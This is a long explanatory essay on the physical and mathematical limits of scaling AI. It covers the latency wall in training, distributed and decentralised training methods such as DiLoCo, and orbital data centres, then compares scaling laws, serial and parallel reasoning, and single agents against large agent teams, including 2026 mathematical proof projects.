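With eight groups, the idle time is 88% for one piece and 18% for 32 pieces. Newer schedules can remove almost all of this idle time by rearranging the backward pass.

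The delay ratio shows which splits can work over long distances. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre. One multiplication in a large training run typically takes a chip 1 to 10 milliseconds. Chips that split a layer over that distance would therefore have a delay ratio of 0.5 to 5 and would spend much of their time waiting. If an update takes 5 seconds, chips that split the data over the same distance would have a delay ratio of 0.001.

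### When chips run short of data

Splitting a run over more chips gives each chip less work, and chips are less efficient on small shares. Multiplying two square grids of numbers with *d* numbers along each side takes about *d*³ multiplications, but the chip has to read and write only about 3*d*² numbers. Halving *d* cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter. An H100 can perform about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. With 8-bit numbers, its arithmetic circuits start to run short of data when the sides of the grids fall below about 900. The links between chips cause the same problem, often before the grids get that small.

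Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs of increasing size and searched for the fastest way to split each one across chips. A chip's utilisation is the share of its maximum arithmetic that it performs, and they counted scaling as efficient until utilisation fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For models that use all their parameters for every token, efficient scaling ended at 3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs on Nvidia's V100 chips, 3 × 10²⁸ on A100s and 2 × 10²⁸ on H100s. The H100 does slightly worse than the older A100 because Nvidia increased its arithmetic speed more than its bandwidth.

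A company can train larger models than this if it accepts lower GPU utilisation. When bandwidth is the limit, utilisation falls roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs, so a thousand times as many GPUs would still do at least a hundred times as much work, but extra GPUs do not help when latency is the limit.

### The latency wall

Two serial dependencies in training cause this limit. The layers have to run in order, as they do when a model writes text, and each update starts from the parameters that the previous update produced. A training run takes at least as long as these steps take in sequence, however many chips it uses.

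Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate a minimum time for the chain, assuming two large multiplications per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. If each multiplication and the exchange of its result take at least *t*ₗ, one update of a model with *L* layers takes at least 4*Lt*ₗ.

The number of updates depends on how much text the model needs. The Chinchilla rule, which comes from experiments on the most efficient use of training compute, recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with *N* parameters that processes *b* tokens per batch then needs 20*N*/*b* updates. To finish in a time *t*, it must satisfy

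(20*N*/*b*) × 4*Lt*ₗ ≤ *t*, so *N* ≤ *bt*/(80*Lt*ₗ).

Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token, or 120*N*² in total. The largest possible run is therefore

*C* = (3/160) × (*bt*/(*Lt*ₗ))² FLOPs.

The paper assumes batches of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and 9 microseconds per matrix multiplication. In its tests on an A100, the shortest multiplication took 4.5 microseconds, and the rest allows for network delay. One update then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so 90 days allow at most 2.16 billion updates. The largest model that could finish training in that time has about 430 trillion parameters and needs 2.2 × 10³¹ FLOPs, a limit called the latency wall.

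A run close to the wall would need a compact machine. Light travels only 900 metres through fibre in the 4.5 microseconds allowed for each layer, so a network that spread each layer over several kilometres would be too slow.

### How far the wall can move

The formula squares most of its inputs, so modest changes to the assumptions have large effects. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat the result as accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. The table applies their formula to some alternative assumptions, changing one at a time.

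| Change | Effect on the largest possible run |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the latency | 100 times as large |
| Nine months of training instead of three | 9 times as large |
| 63 million tokens per batch instead of 4 million | about 250 times as large |
| 500 tokens per parameter instead of 20 | 25 times smaller |

The last three changes reflect how training has developed since the paper. Epoch AI finds that the longest training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and that about nine months is the longest that makes economic sense. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with batches of up to 63 million tokens. Developers also train on far more text per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to use. Together the three changes put the wall at about 2 × 10³³ FLOPs, some 90 times as high as in 2024.

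Lower latency would help too, but according to Epoch AI, it has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important property of these chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think technology like today's could cut it about tenfold at most, since the delay would then be only several times that of an ordinary memory access.

Larger batches are the most promising way past the wall, since they do more work per update. A batch gives a noisy estimate of the best way to change the parameters, and adding text reduces the noise. In the formula the paper uses, the progress from one update is

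Δ = Δₘₐₓ/(1 + *B*/*b*),

where Δₘₐₓ is the progress an infinitely large batch would make and *B* is the critical batch size. A batch of size *B* makes half the maximum progress, and one ten times as large makes 91%. That is ten times the computation for less than twice the progress.

Nobody knows how fast the critical batch size grows as models improve. The main case assumes that it grows slowly, at about the same rate as the number of layers, so the two effects cancel. With the faster growth that DeepSeek's researchers reported, efficient scaling would end at 3 × 10³³ FLOPs instead of 2 × 10²⁸. The wall could then be as high as 3 × 10³⁶ FLOPs, and a run that size would use more energy than the world now uses in a year. At 2024 rental prices, even a run of 10³⁰ FLOPs would have cost over a trillion dollars.

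The paper's main simulation used H100s in groups of eight, with fast links within each group and slower links between groups. Nvidia's newer GB200 racks connect 72 GPUs with fast links, so bandwidth limits them less. In the paper's calculation for H100s with faster links between groups, bandwidth was no longer the main constraint, and latency began to lower utilisation at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOPs.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a gigawatt site can carry out a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs. That is about a seventh of the size at which H100s would become inefficient, and less than 1/7,000 of the original wall. Training in sequence does create a wall, but limits on power and money will probably stop companies well before they reach it.

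### A training run spread over the planet

Suppose that chips on opposite sides of the Earth share the work of every layer of a model. A signal takes about 0.1 seconds to travel halfway round the planet through fibre, so a round trip takes about 0.2 seconds. That allows about 39 million exchanges in 90 days. A model with 100 layers that needs one exchange per layer in both the forward and backward passes uses 200 exchanges per update, so it could complete about 195,000 updates in that time.

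DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 235,000 updates with batches of 63 million tokens. A planet-wide machine could do that many updates in 109 days if latency were the only limit on its speed.

Bandwidth is a greater obstacle than signal delay. If the model represents each token by 12,288 numbers of 16 bits, every exchange of a batch of 63 million tokens involves sending 12 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit business internet connection would take about 21 minutes to send them, over 6,000 times as long as the signal delay. At that speed, the machine would complete 31 updates in 90 days instead of 195,000. Sending the data in 0.2 seconds would take 62 terabits per second, almost a third of the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

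Splitting training by data requires far fewer exchanges, though each one includes every parameter. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes such a design for a 10-gigawatt run in the eastern United States. The design places data centres beside 23 gas power plants with spare capacity and connects them with a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre.

The run trains a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens. Extrapolating from published experiments, Epoch AI expects a batch of 1.1 billion tokens to be useful at that scale, so the run needs 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, the run can spend about 5 seconds on each update. The signal delay around the ring is 24 milliseconds. Sending the proposed changes takes another 190 milliseconds, even with links of 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second, 30 times MAREA's capacity.

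If the sites stopped work during every exchange, the run would take about 5% longer. The network would cost roughly $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the chips. Distance is therefore a minor problem for this run if its owner buys enough bandwidth. This depends heavily on the batch size. With a batch of 63 million tokens, each update would take less than 0.3 seconds, and the exchange would take nearly as long as the computation.

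### Runs that already cross between sites

Google has trained models this way for several years. Gemini-scale runs use "superpods", which are large groups of Google's own AI chips. *Multicluster training*, a set of technical notes, reports that Google has connected superpods within and across data centres. Each superpod holds one copy of the model, and the copies combine their proposed changes at every update. Epoch AI reports that Google split Gemini 2.5's training among nearby buildings, and that Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

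Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart, with a dedicated fibre network, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. A signal takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel between them. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes the system as a network of sites supporting one training job. But Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) also says the network lets Microsoft move many kinds of work between sites to keep its GPUs busy. Neither statement shows how much of any model's training was split between the two sites.

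Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* explains that Microsoft still shortens the cables inside each site by stacking racks in three dimensions, because even tens of metres of extra fibre cause measurable delay when chips exchange results millions of times. Fifty metres of fibre add a quarter of a microsecond to each trip.

Companies spread computers over several sites mainly because a single site can't get enough electricity or cooling. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, reports that these limits are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to connect regions. Companies also keep enlarging individual sites. Meta has finished the first phase of Prometheus, a cluster planned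 to draw about a gigawatt. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Prometheus*, credit the cluster with making Meta's Muse models possible. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large campuses while they can get the power, because a run within one campus is simpler and less likely to fail.

### Synchronising less often

Sites also need much less bandwidth if they do not combine their results at every update. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of updates. The sites then average the changes in their parameters since the last exchange and use the result to update a shared set of parameters, from which they all continue. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's developers found sites could make up to 500 updates between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Exchanging once every 500 updates cuts the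 total data sent by a factor of 500.

The original method still sends all the parameters in one burst. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends them in fragments at different times while the chips keep training. In both versions, the sites have to keep pace with one another, so one slow or broken site delays the rest.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for slower ones, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that breaks down can copy up-to-date parameters from another and rejoin. Most of the experiments used 24 fragments, each exchanged once every 24 updates.

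The researchers tested models with up to 9 billion parameters, and quality stayed close to that of standard training. A 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on tests of text understanding, compared with 70.1% for the standard method. In Douillard (2026), *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind also describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training finished more than 20 times as fast as it would have with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the required bandwidth fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

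Chip failures are another reason to divide a large machine. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million has a failure every 26 seconds. In simulations by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, a cluster of this size training in lockstep did useful work 58% of the time, even though it could drop failed parts and carry on. Dividing it into eight independent groups raised this to 88%. With 2.4 million chips, the figures were 40% for one group and 86% for 16 groups.

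Loosely coordinated training becomes less efficient as the number of groups grows. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one group to eight lowered quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation as a single site for the same result. The newer method might do better, but nobody has published a test with a model near the size of the leading ones.

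### Training over the internet

Some companies use these methods to combine computers that belong to many different owners. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 over such connections would take about 5,000 years if the computers exchanged results at every update. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet by having contributors' computers work independently for about 38 minutes between exchanges. Each exchange took 7 minutes, so the computers were computing 84% of the time.

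At the end of 2025, the largest runs of this kind used about a thousandth of the computation of the leading models. Their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the leading models. Epoch AI expects better compression to make much larger runs technically possible, but doubts that volunteers and small companies can collect enough chips to catch up this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In 100 days at that rate, it could complete a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, similar to those of leading models from 2023 and 2024.

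### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put AI computers in space, where some orbits get nearly constant sunlight and the computers wouldn't need power from a local grid. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 chip in November 2025. In the same month, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for groups of satellites that carry its AI chips and communicate by laser, with two test satellites due in early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for orbital computing. These are early tests and plans, and nothing in orbit is close to matching New Carlisle's computing power.

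Heat and power determine how large such a machine would have to be. A perfect flat radiator at 300 kelvin gives off about 920 watts per square metre, counting both faces. Radiating New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts would take 1.1 square kilometres of radiator, even if it absorbed no heat from the Sun or the Earth. Generating that much power would take about 3 square kilometres of solar panels that turn a quarter of the sunlight into electricity.

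The delay between satellites depends on how far apart they fly. Google's example is a cluster with a radius of one kilometre, which light can cross in 7 microseconds. That is less than the time the latency-wall calculation allows for one multiplication. If satellites were spread around the Earth at a height of 650 kilometres, a signal would take at least 74 milliseconds to reach the opposite side. A close formation could therefore train a model much as computers in one building do, if its laser links had enough bandwidth, while satellites spread around the Earth would need something like DiLoCo.

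### One training run, many copies

Running a model takes a much smaller machine than training it. Training has to process trillions of tokens in a few months, while a trained model only has to process the current request. Erdil calculates, using simplifying assumptions, that Llama 3 70B runs fastest on only 26 GPUs. Larger models need more, but still only a tiny fraction of the chips in a large data centre.

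A site with New Carlisle's power could run about 7,000 GB200 racks, at 132 kilowatts per rack plus 10% for other equipment. If one copy of a model filled a rack, the site would hold about 7,000 copies, each serving many users at once. The copies would have the same parameters, but they would have access to each other's work only if software passed messages between them, as it does in teams of AI agents. Doubling the size of the site would double the number of copies without making any of them larger or faster.

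Even training now consists partly of running separate copies. In reinforcement learning, copies of a model attempt tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. For INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, Prime Intellect generated the attempts on more than 800 computers or groups of computers connected over the internet. Epoch AI reports that generating the attempts used four times as much computation as updating the parameters. The copies don't have to wait for one another, and they can work with parameters that are several updates old. One copy's discoveries reach the others only when the next set of parameters arrives.

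## Experiments with larger models and larger teams of agents

A company with more chips can train a larger model, let a model reason for longer, or run more copies of it as a team. Researchers have measured how much each of these helps, mostly at modest scales. The gains depend heavily on how much of the work must be done in sequence.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.94 is equivalent to guessing among about seven equally likely tokens.

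In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls smoothly as models, training data and computation grow, with each tenfold increase lowering it by roughly the same percentage. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted the formula

*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is their estimate of the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters and a limited amount of text. The Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from the same work.

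Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94, of which 0.08 comes from its limited size and 0.16 from its limited text. Ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text would take 100 times the computation and lower the loss to 1.81. With the same text, even an infinitely large model would only reach 1.85. The constants apply to the data and methods of 2022, but the formula shows why a larger model needs more data to make good use of its size.

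### What a lower loss is worth

A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 could matter a lot or very little, because the loss is an average over all tokens. The model may have become slightly better at predicting every comma, or it may have stopped making mistakes at the few tokens an argument depends on.

Small improvements matter most in long tasks, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show with a simple model. Suppose that an AI gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and that one mistake ruins the task. It then completes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*, and the longest task it can complete with probability *s* has

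*H* = ln *s*/ln *p*

steps. The table gives this length for an even chance of success.

| Accuracy on each step | Steps completed with 50% probability |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times as long. The benefit is slight at lower accuracies, where going from 50% to 60% raises the length from 1 step to 1.4.

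Sinha and colleagues then tested real models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, and the gains did not seem to shrink between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters.

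The models made more mistakes once the text in front of them contained their own earlier mistakes, whereas the formula assumes constant accuracy. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering did. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

The early scaling laws describe dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models are sparse. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. A team at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, reported in 2025 that a sparse model using 0.85 billion parameters per token matched a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both were trained on the same amount of text, but the sparse one needed less than a seventh of the computation. Extra parameters can therefore help even if the model uses only a small share of them at a time, though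 they still take up memory.

### One long chain of reasoning or many short ones

A model can also spend more computation on a question after training. It can write one long chain of reasoning, in which each step builds on the last, or make many separate attempts. A program then chooses among the attempts by taking the most common answer (majority voting) or by using a checker to pick the best one.

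For the same total number of tokens, one long chain of reasoning usually gives better results than parallel attempts followed by a vote. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared the two approaches using five open models on three reasoning tests. Chains that built on earlier attempts beat parallel voting in 95.6% of configurations, by up to 46.7%. *L1* (2025), in a smaller comparison, also found that parallel attempts almost always did worse for the same number of tokens, although voting still improved some models' results by more than 10%.

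In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied questions about whether points in a network are connected. They proved that for certain networks, one long chain of reasoning has an exponential advantage over many short ones. Answering such a question may require following a path link by link. An attempt that stops halfway can only guess, and taking a majority vote among such guesses doesn't make the answer reliable.

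Other experiments favour parallel attempts. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), majority voting did better than having a model repeatedly revise its answer, on tests of competition mathematics and graduate-level science. This is weak evidence against long chains of reasoning, because revising a finished answer is different from reasoning for longer before giving one, and the researchers ran the revision method only once because of its cost. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) has a stronger result. Models that skipped their usual reasoning and made many short attempts could beat a single attempt with full reasoning. They also finished much sooner, since parallel attempts take only as long as the slowest one. Parallel attempts are a good choice when time matters more than the total number of tokens and a short attempt has a fair chance of success.

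The chance that a single attempt succeeds limits what repeated attempts can do. If that chance is *q*, at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. A problem that a model solves one time in ten takes 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success. One that it solves one time in a million takes 2.3 million attempts, and something must then pick out the correct answer from the wrong ones. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the resulting plateau, in which each new problem often needs exponentially more computation once the easy ones are solved. Majority voting is weaker still, because it fails whenever some wrong answer is more common than the right one.

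### Amdahl's law

By Amdahl's law, the part of a job that must be done in sequence limits the total speed-up, no matter how many workers share the rest.

Suppose a job would take one worker 100 hours, and one of those hours is serial. A million workers could finish the other 99 hours of work in about a third of a second, but the whole job would still take an hour.

| Workers | Speed-up when 1% of the work is serial |
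|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 times |
| 100 | 50 times |
| 1,000 | 91 times |
| 10,000 | 99 times |
| 1 million | just under 100 times |

Under Amdahl's law, a million workers can be half a million times as fast as one only if no more than about one millionth of the work has to be done in sequence. In a job that would take one worker a year, that is 32 seconds. The law also assumes that workers never have to talk to each other, so real teams do worse.

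More workers still help if there is more to do. If the parallel part of the job grows a thousandfold while the serial hour stays the same, a million workers can do the larger job in just over an hour.

### The serial scaling hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress on many important problems, including reasoning and decision making, requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. Its example is Sudoku. A solver can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others, so extra helpers would have little to do. A large set of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but more processors would speed up only the easy set.

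The formal definition uses circuits of simple logic gates. A problem counts as parallel if a circuit of manageable size can solve it with a number of layers that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length, so the circuit stays shallow even for very long inputs. If no such circuit exists, the problem is inherently serial. Making a circuit shallower than a problem requires can mean making it exponentially wider, and it soon becomes impossible to build.

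Liu and colleagues list several problems they believe are inherently serial. One is predicting a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change step by step according to simple rules. An automaton called Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so in general nobody can find its state after many steps without working through the steps in between. Predicting the motion of balls that bounce off walls and each other is hard for the same reason, since a suitable arrangement of them can act as a computer. Wolfram calls a similar idea computational irreducibility.

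A transformer, the design behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential steps in one pass, no matter how many parameters each layer has. Writing out a chain of reasoning removes this limit, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. This is consistent with the experiments in which long chains beat many short ones.

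The argument assumes that some problems which ordinary computers solve efficiently have no efficient parallel solution. Most theorists accept this, but nobody has proved it. The argument also concerns only the hardest cases of a problem. Most practical cases might have parallel solutions, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and an approximate answer may be good enough, as it is in weather forecasting. Applying Amdahl's law also requires knowing how much of a real project, such as designing a drug, is serial, and the theory can't supply that number.

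If the hypothesis is right, making a mind larger by adding processors would help less with these problems than making it faster. Liu and colleagues recommend investing in processors with higher clock rates and shorter delays. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) describes long serial computations as nearly the worst case for current hardware, which then spends much of its time accessing memory and starting many small operations.

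### One agent against a team

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or running code, and looking at the results. A team of agents can divide a task, but each agent has only the information it has gathered itself or received from the others.

The most systematic comparison of single agents and teams is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025). They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the strongest models. Each model worked alone and in four types of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. Centralised teams had a lead agent that assigned and checked the work. In decentralised teams, all the agents debated one another, and hybrid teams had a leader and some direct contact between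 members. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so the experiment tested whether dividing a fixed amount of computation among agents helps.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best team, relative to one agent | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% |
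| System administration and other command-line work | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Teams did well at financial analysis because one agent could study a company's filings while another read the news and a third looked at the company's operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on earlier ones. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Giving the first two jobs to separate agents was unnecessary, and the messages about them used up tokens the team needed for thinking.

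Coordination was expensive everywhere. Independent teams took 58% more turns than a single agent, centralised teams 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more. For an average team of *n* agents, the total number of turns grew as

*T* = 2.72(*n* + 0.5)^1.724,

so doubling a large team more than tripled its turns. Kim and colleagues conclude that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team has more than three or four members.

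They also report that teams tend to do worse than a single agent when that agent alone succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This pattern correctly predicted the outcome in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in the two software benchmarks. But the statistical support for it weakens once the analysis accounts for the results coming from only six kinds of task. The models are also more than a year old, and the largest team had nine agents.

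Newer tests of ordinary programming had similar results. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on Vibe Code Bench, a programming test, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only one of the four comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in score. Vals AI suggests that buyers consider paying for more reasoning by one agent instead. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, the tokens used per agent increased again, and the total kept rising.

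Sharing discoveries can make a large difference on harder problems. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents had no fixed roles and could leave files for one another in a shared folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team matched the success rate of four times as many agents working separately, and larger teams had a larger advantage. Teams reliably solved some tasks that no single agent could. Four communicating agents also shrank a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes at 99.4% accuracy. The smallest that people had managed was 2,461 bytes, and the best of four agents working separately reached 3,160.

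An agent working on these problems can see how well it is doing, so the others can tell which ideas to copy. Park and colleagues found that separate agents may do better when computing is scarce or there is no clear measure of progress. Hierarchy also matters. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work well together when they can use each other as tools, with a clear request and result, but struggle to cooperate as long-lived equals.

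### Teams of a thousand agents and more

Two mathematical projects in 2026 used far larger teams. The better documented one produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995. The agents had to write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

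Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, compares two attempts by Anthropic.

| | September 2026 | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | about a seventh as long |
| Coordination | Specialised platform and a researcher | One lead agent, shared database |

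The second team finished about nine times as fast, but the number of agents was not the only change. It also used a newer model and started with 47 lemmas (smaller proved results) from the first attempt. It had a list of 60 statements to prove, so much of the work of dividing up the problem was already done.

The project shows that a large team of agents needs a shared record of its work and more than one computer. Anthropic's early attempts failed because agents lost track of what the others had finished. In later tests, a single shared computer ran short of memory, disk space or processing power at about 100 agents. For the final run, Anthropic gave each agent its own virtual machine and a connection to a shared database, where agents claimed tasks and recorded results. An agent could then find what it needed without messaging 999 others.

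Each agent wrote about 2 million tokens on average, over 400 times the 4,800 tokens available to a whole team in a typical trial by Kim and colleagues. Their formula predicts about 400 turns per agent for a team of 1,000. An agent can fit that many turns into 2 million tokens, but a team that size could not fit them into 4,800. Their limit of three or four agents therefore applies to small token budgets and is weak evidence about large projects.

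OpenAI used even more agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 agents running an unreleased model worked for 88 hours and proved in Lean that the equations can break down at a point. Groups of agents followed different lines of reasoning, and OpenAI's researchers carried useful ideas from one group to another, so it is hard to say what the agents would have achieved by themselves.

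Mathematics is a nearly ideal subject for such teams because a long proof splits into lemmas that agents can work on separately, and Lean rejects any faulty piece before others build on it. These projects are good evidence that thousands of agents can work usefully on one problem, as Bostrom's collective superintelligence would require, but much weaker evidence that they could do so when their work is harder to check.

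### More speed or more ability?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, treats a team as another way of using computation to answer a question. Clark's *Import AI 475* (2026) summarises his estimate that a team of four agents needs about twice as many tokens as one agent to do equally well. Each member writes half as many tokens as the single agent would, so the team can finish in half the time. Ord also estimates that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, because the agents partly duplicate each other's work.

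The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, concludes that adding agents mainly speeds up work and helps much less with harder problems, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop. Park and colleagues' results count against a strict version of this view, since their teams solved tasks that no single agent could. Naam's broader point about diminishing returns fits most of the evidence, though he admits there is less data than he would like.

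### Will people and institutions set the pace?

Work that involves the outside world has serial steps that no number of agents can remove. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than the technology's capability will. Two of them made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI with electricity and the internet. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative.

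Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years. If a new drug takes ten years, seven of them in trials, instant discovery would save only three years. They think such delays could be reduced, and want researchers to ask how institutions could test drugs faster without losing safety.

They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. They see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and tasks whose answers are not. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. As another sign of bottlenecks, Naam cites OpenAI, which came to use 124 times as many tokens per researcher while each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

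The strongest evidence against them is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees to examine whether AI was speeding up the company's work. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

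The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Even if the estimate is right, it does not weaken the argument about medicine and other institutions, because a faster AI laboratory does not shorten a clinical trial. It does more to weaken the expectation that human organisations will hold back AI research itself, because an AI company can test new ideas on its own computers and needs few outsiders' permission to use the results. It is still unclear whether progress on well-defined tasks will carry over to choosing research questions and judging new ideas.

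### A million times larger

Existing formulas can be used to calculate a result for any size, including sizes far beyond those tested in the experiments they are based on. The table shows the results of some of these formulas for a millionfold increase.

| What grows a million times | What the formula gives |
|---|---|
| Parameters of a model like Chinchilla, with the same text | Loss falls from 1.94 to 1.85 |
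| Both parameters and text | Loss falls to 1.694, just above the estimated minimum of 1.69 |
| Independent attempts, with a perfect checker | A 90% chance on problems that one attempt solves once in 430,000 tries |
| Workers, when 1% of the job is serial | Almost 100 times the speed |
| Agents in a team, by Ord's estimate | As much as 730 to 16,000 times as many tokens for one agent |

The scaling law has the most experiments behind it, but training on a million times Chinchilla's text would take about 130 million words for every person alive. A model that large would have to learn mostly from something other than human writing, such as its own attempts at problems, and the formula does not cover that. The latency wall might also stop the training run. No one knows what a model with nearly the minimum loss could do, because the minimum is an estimate and a small difference in loss can correspond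 to a large difference in ability.

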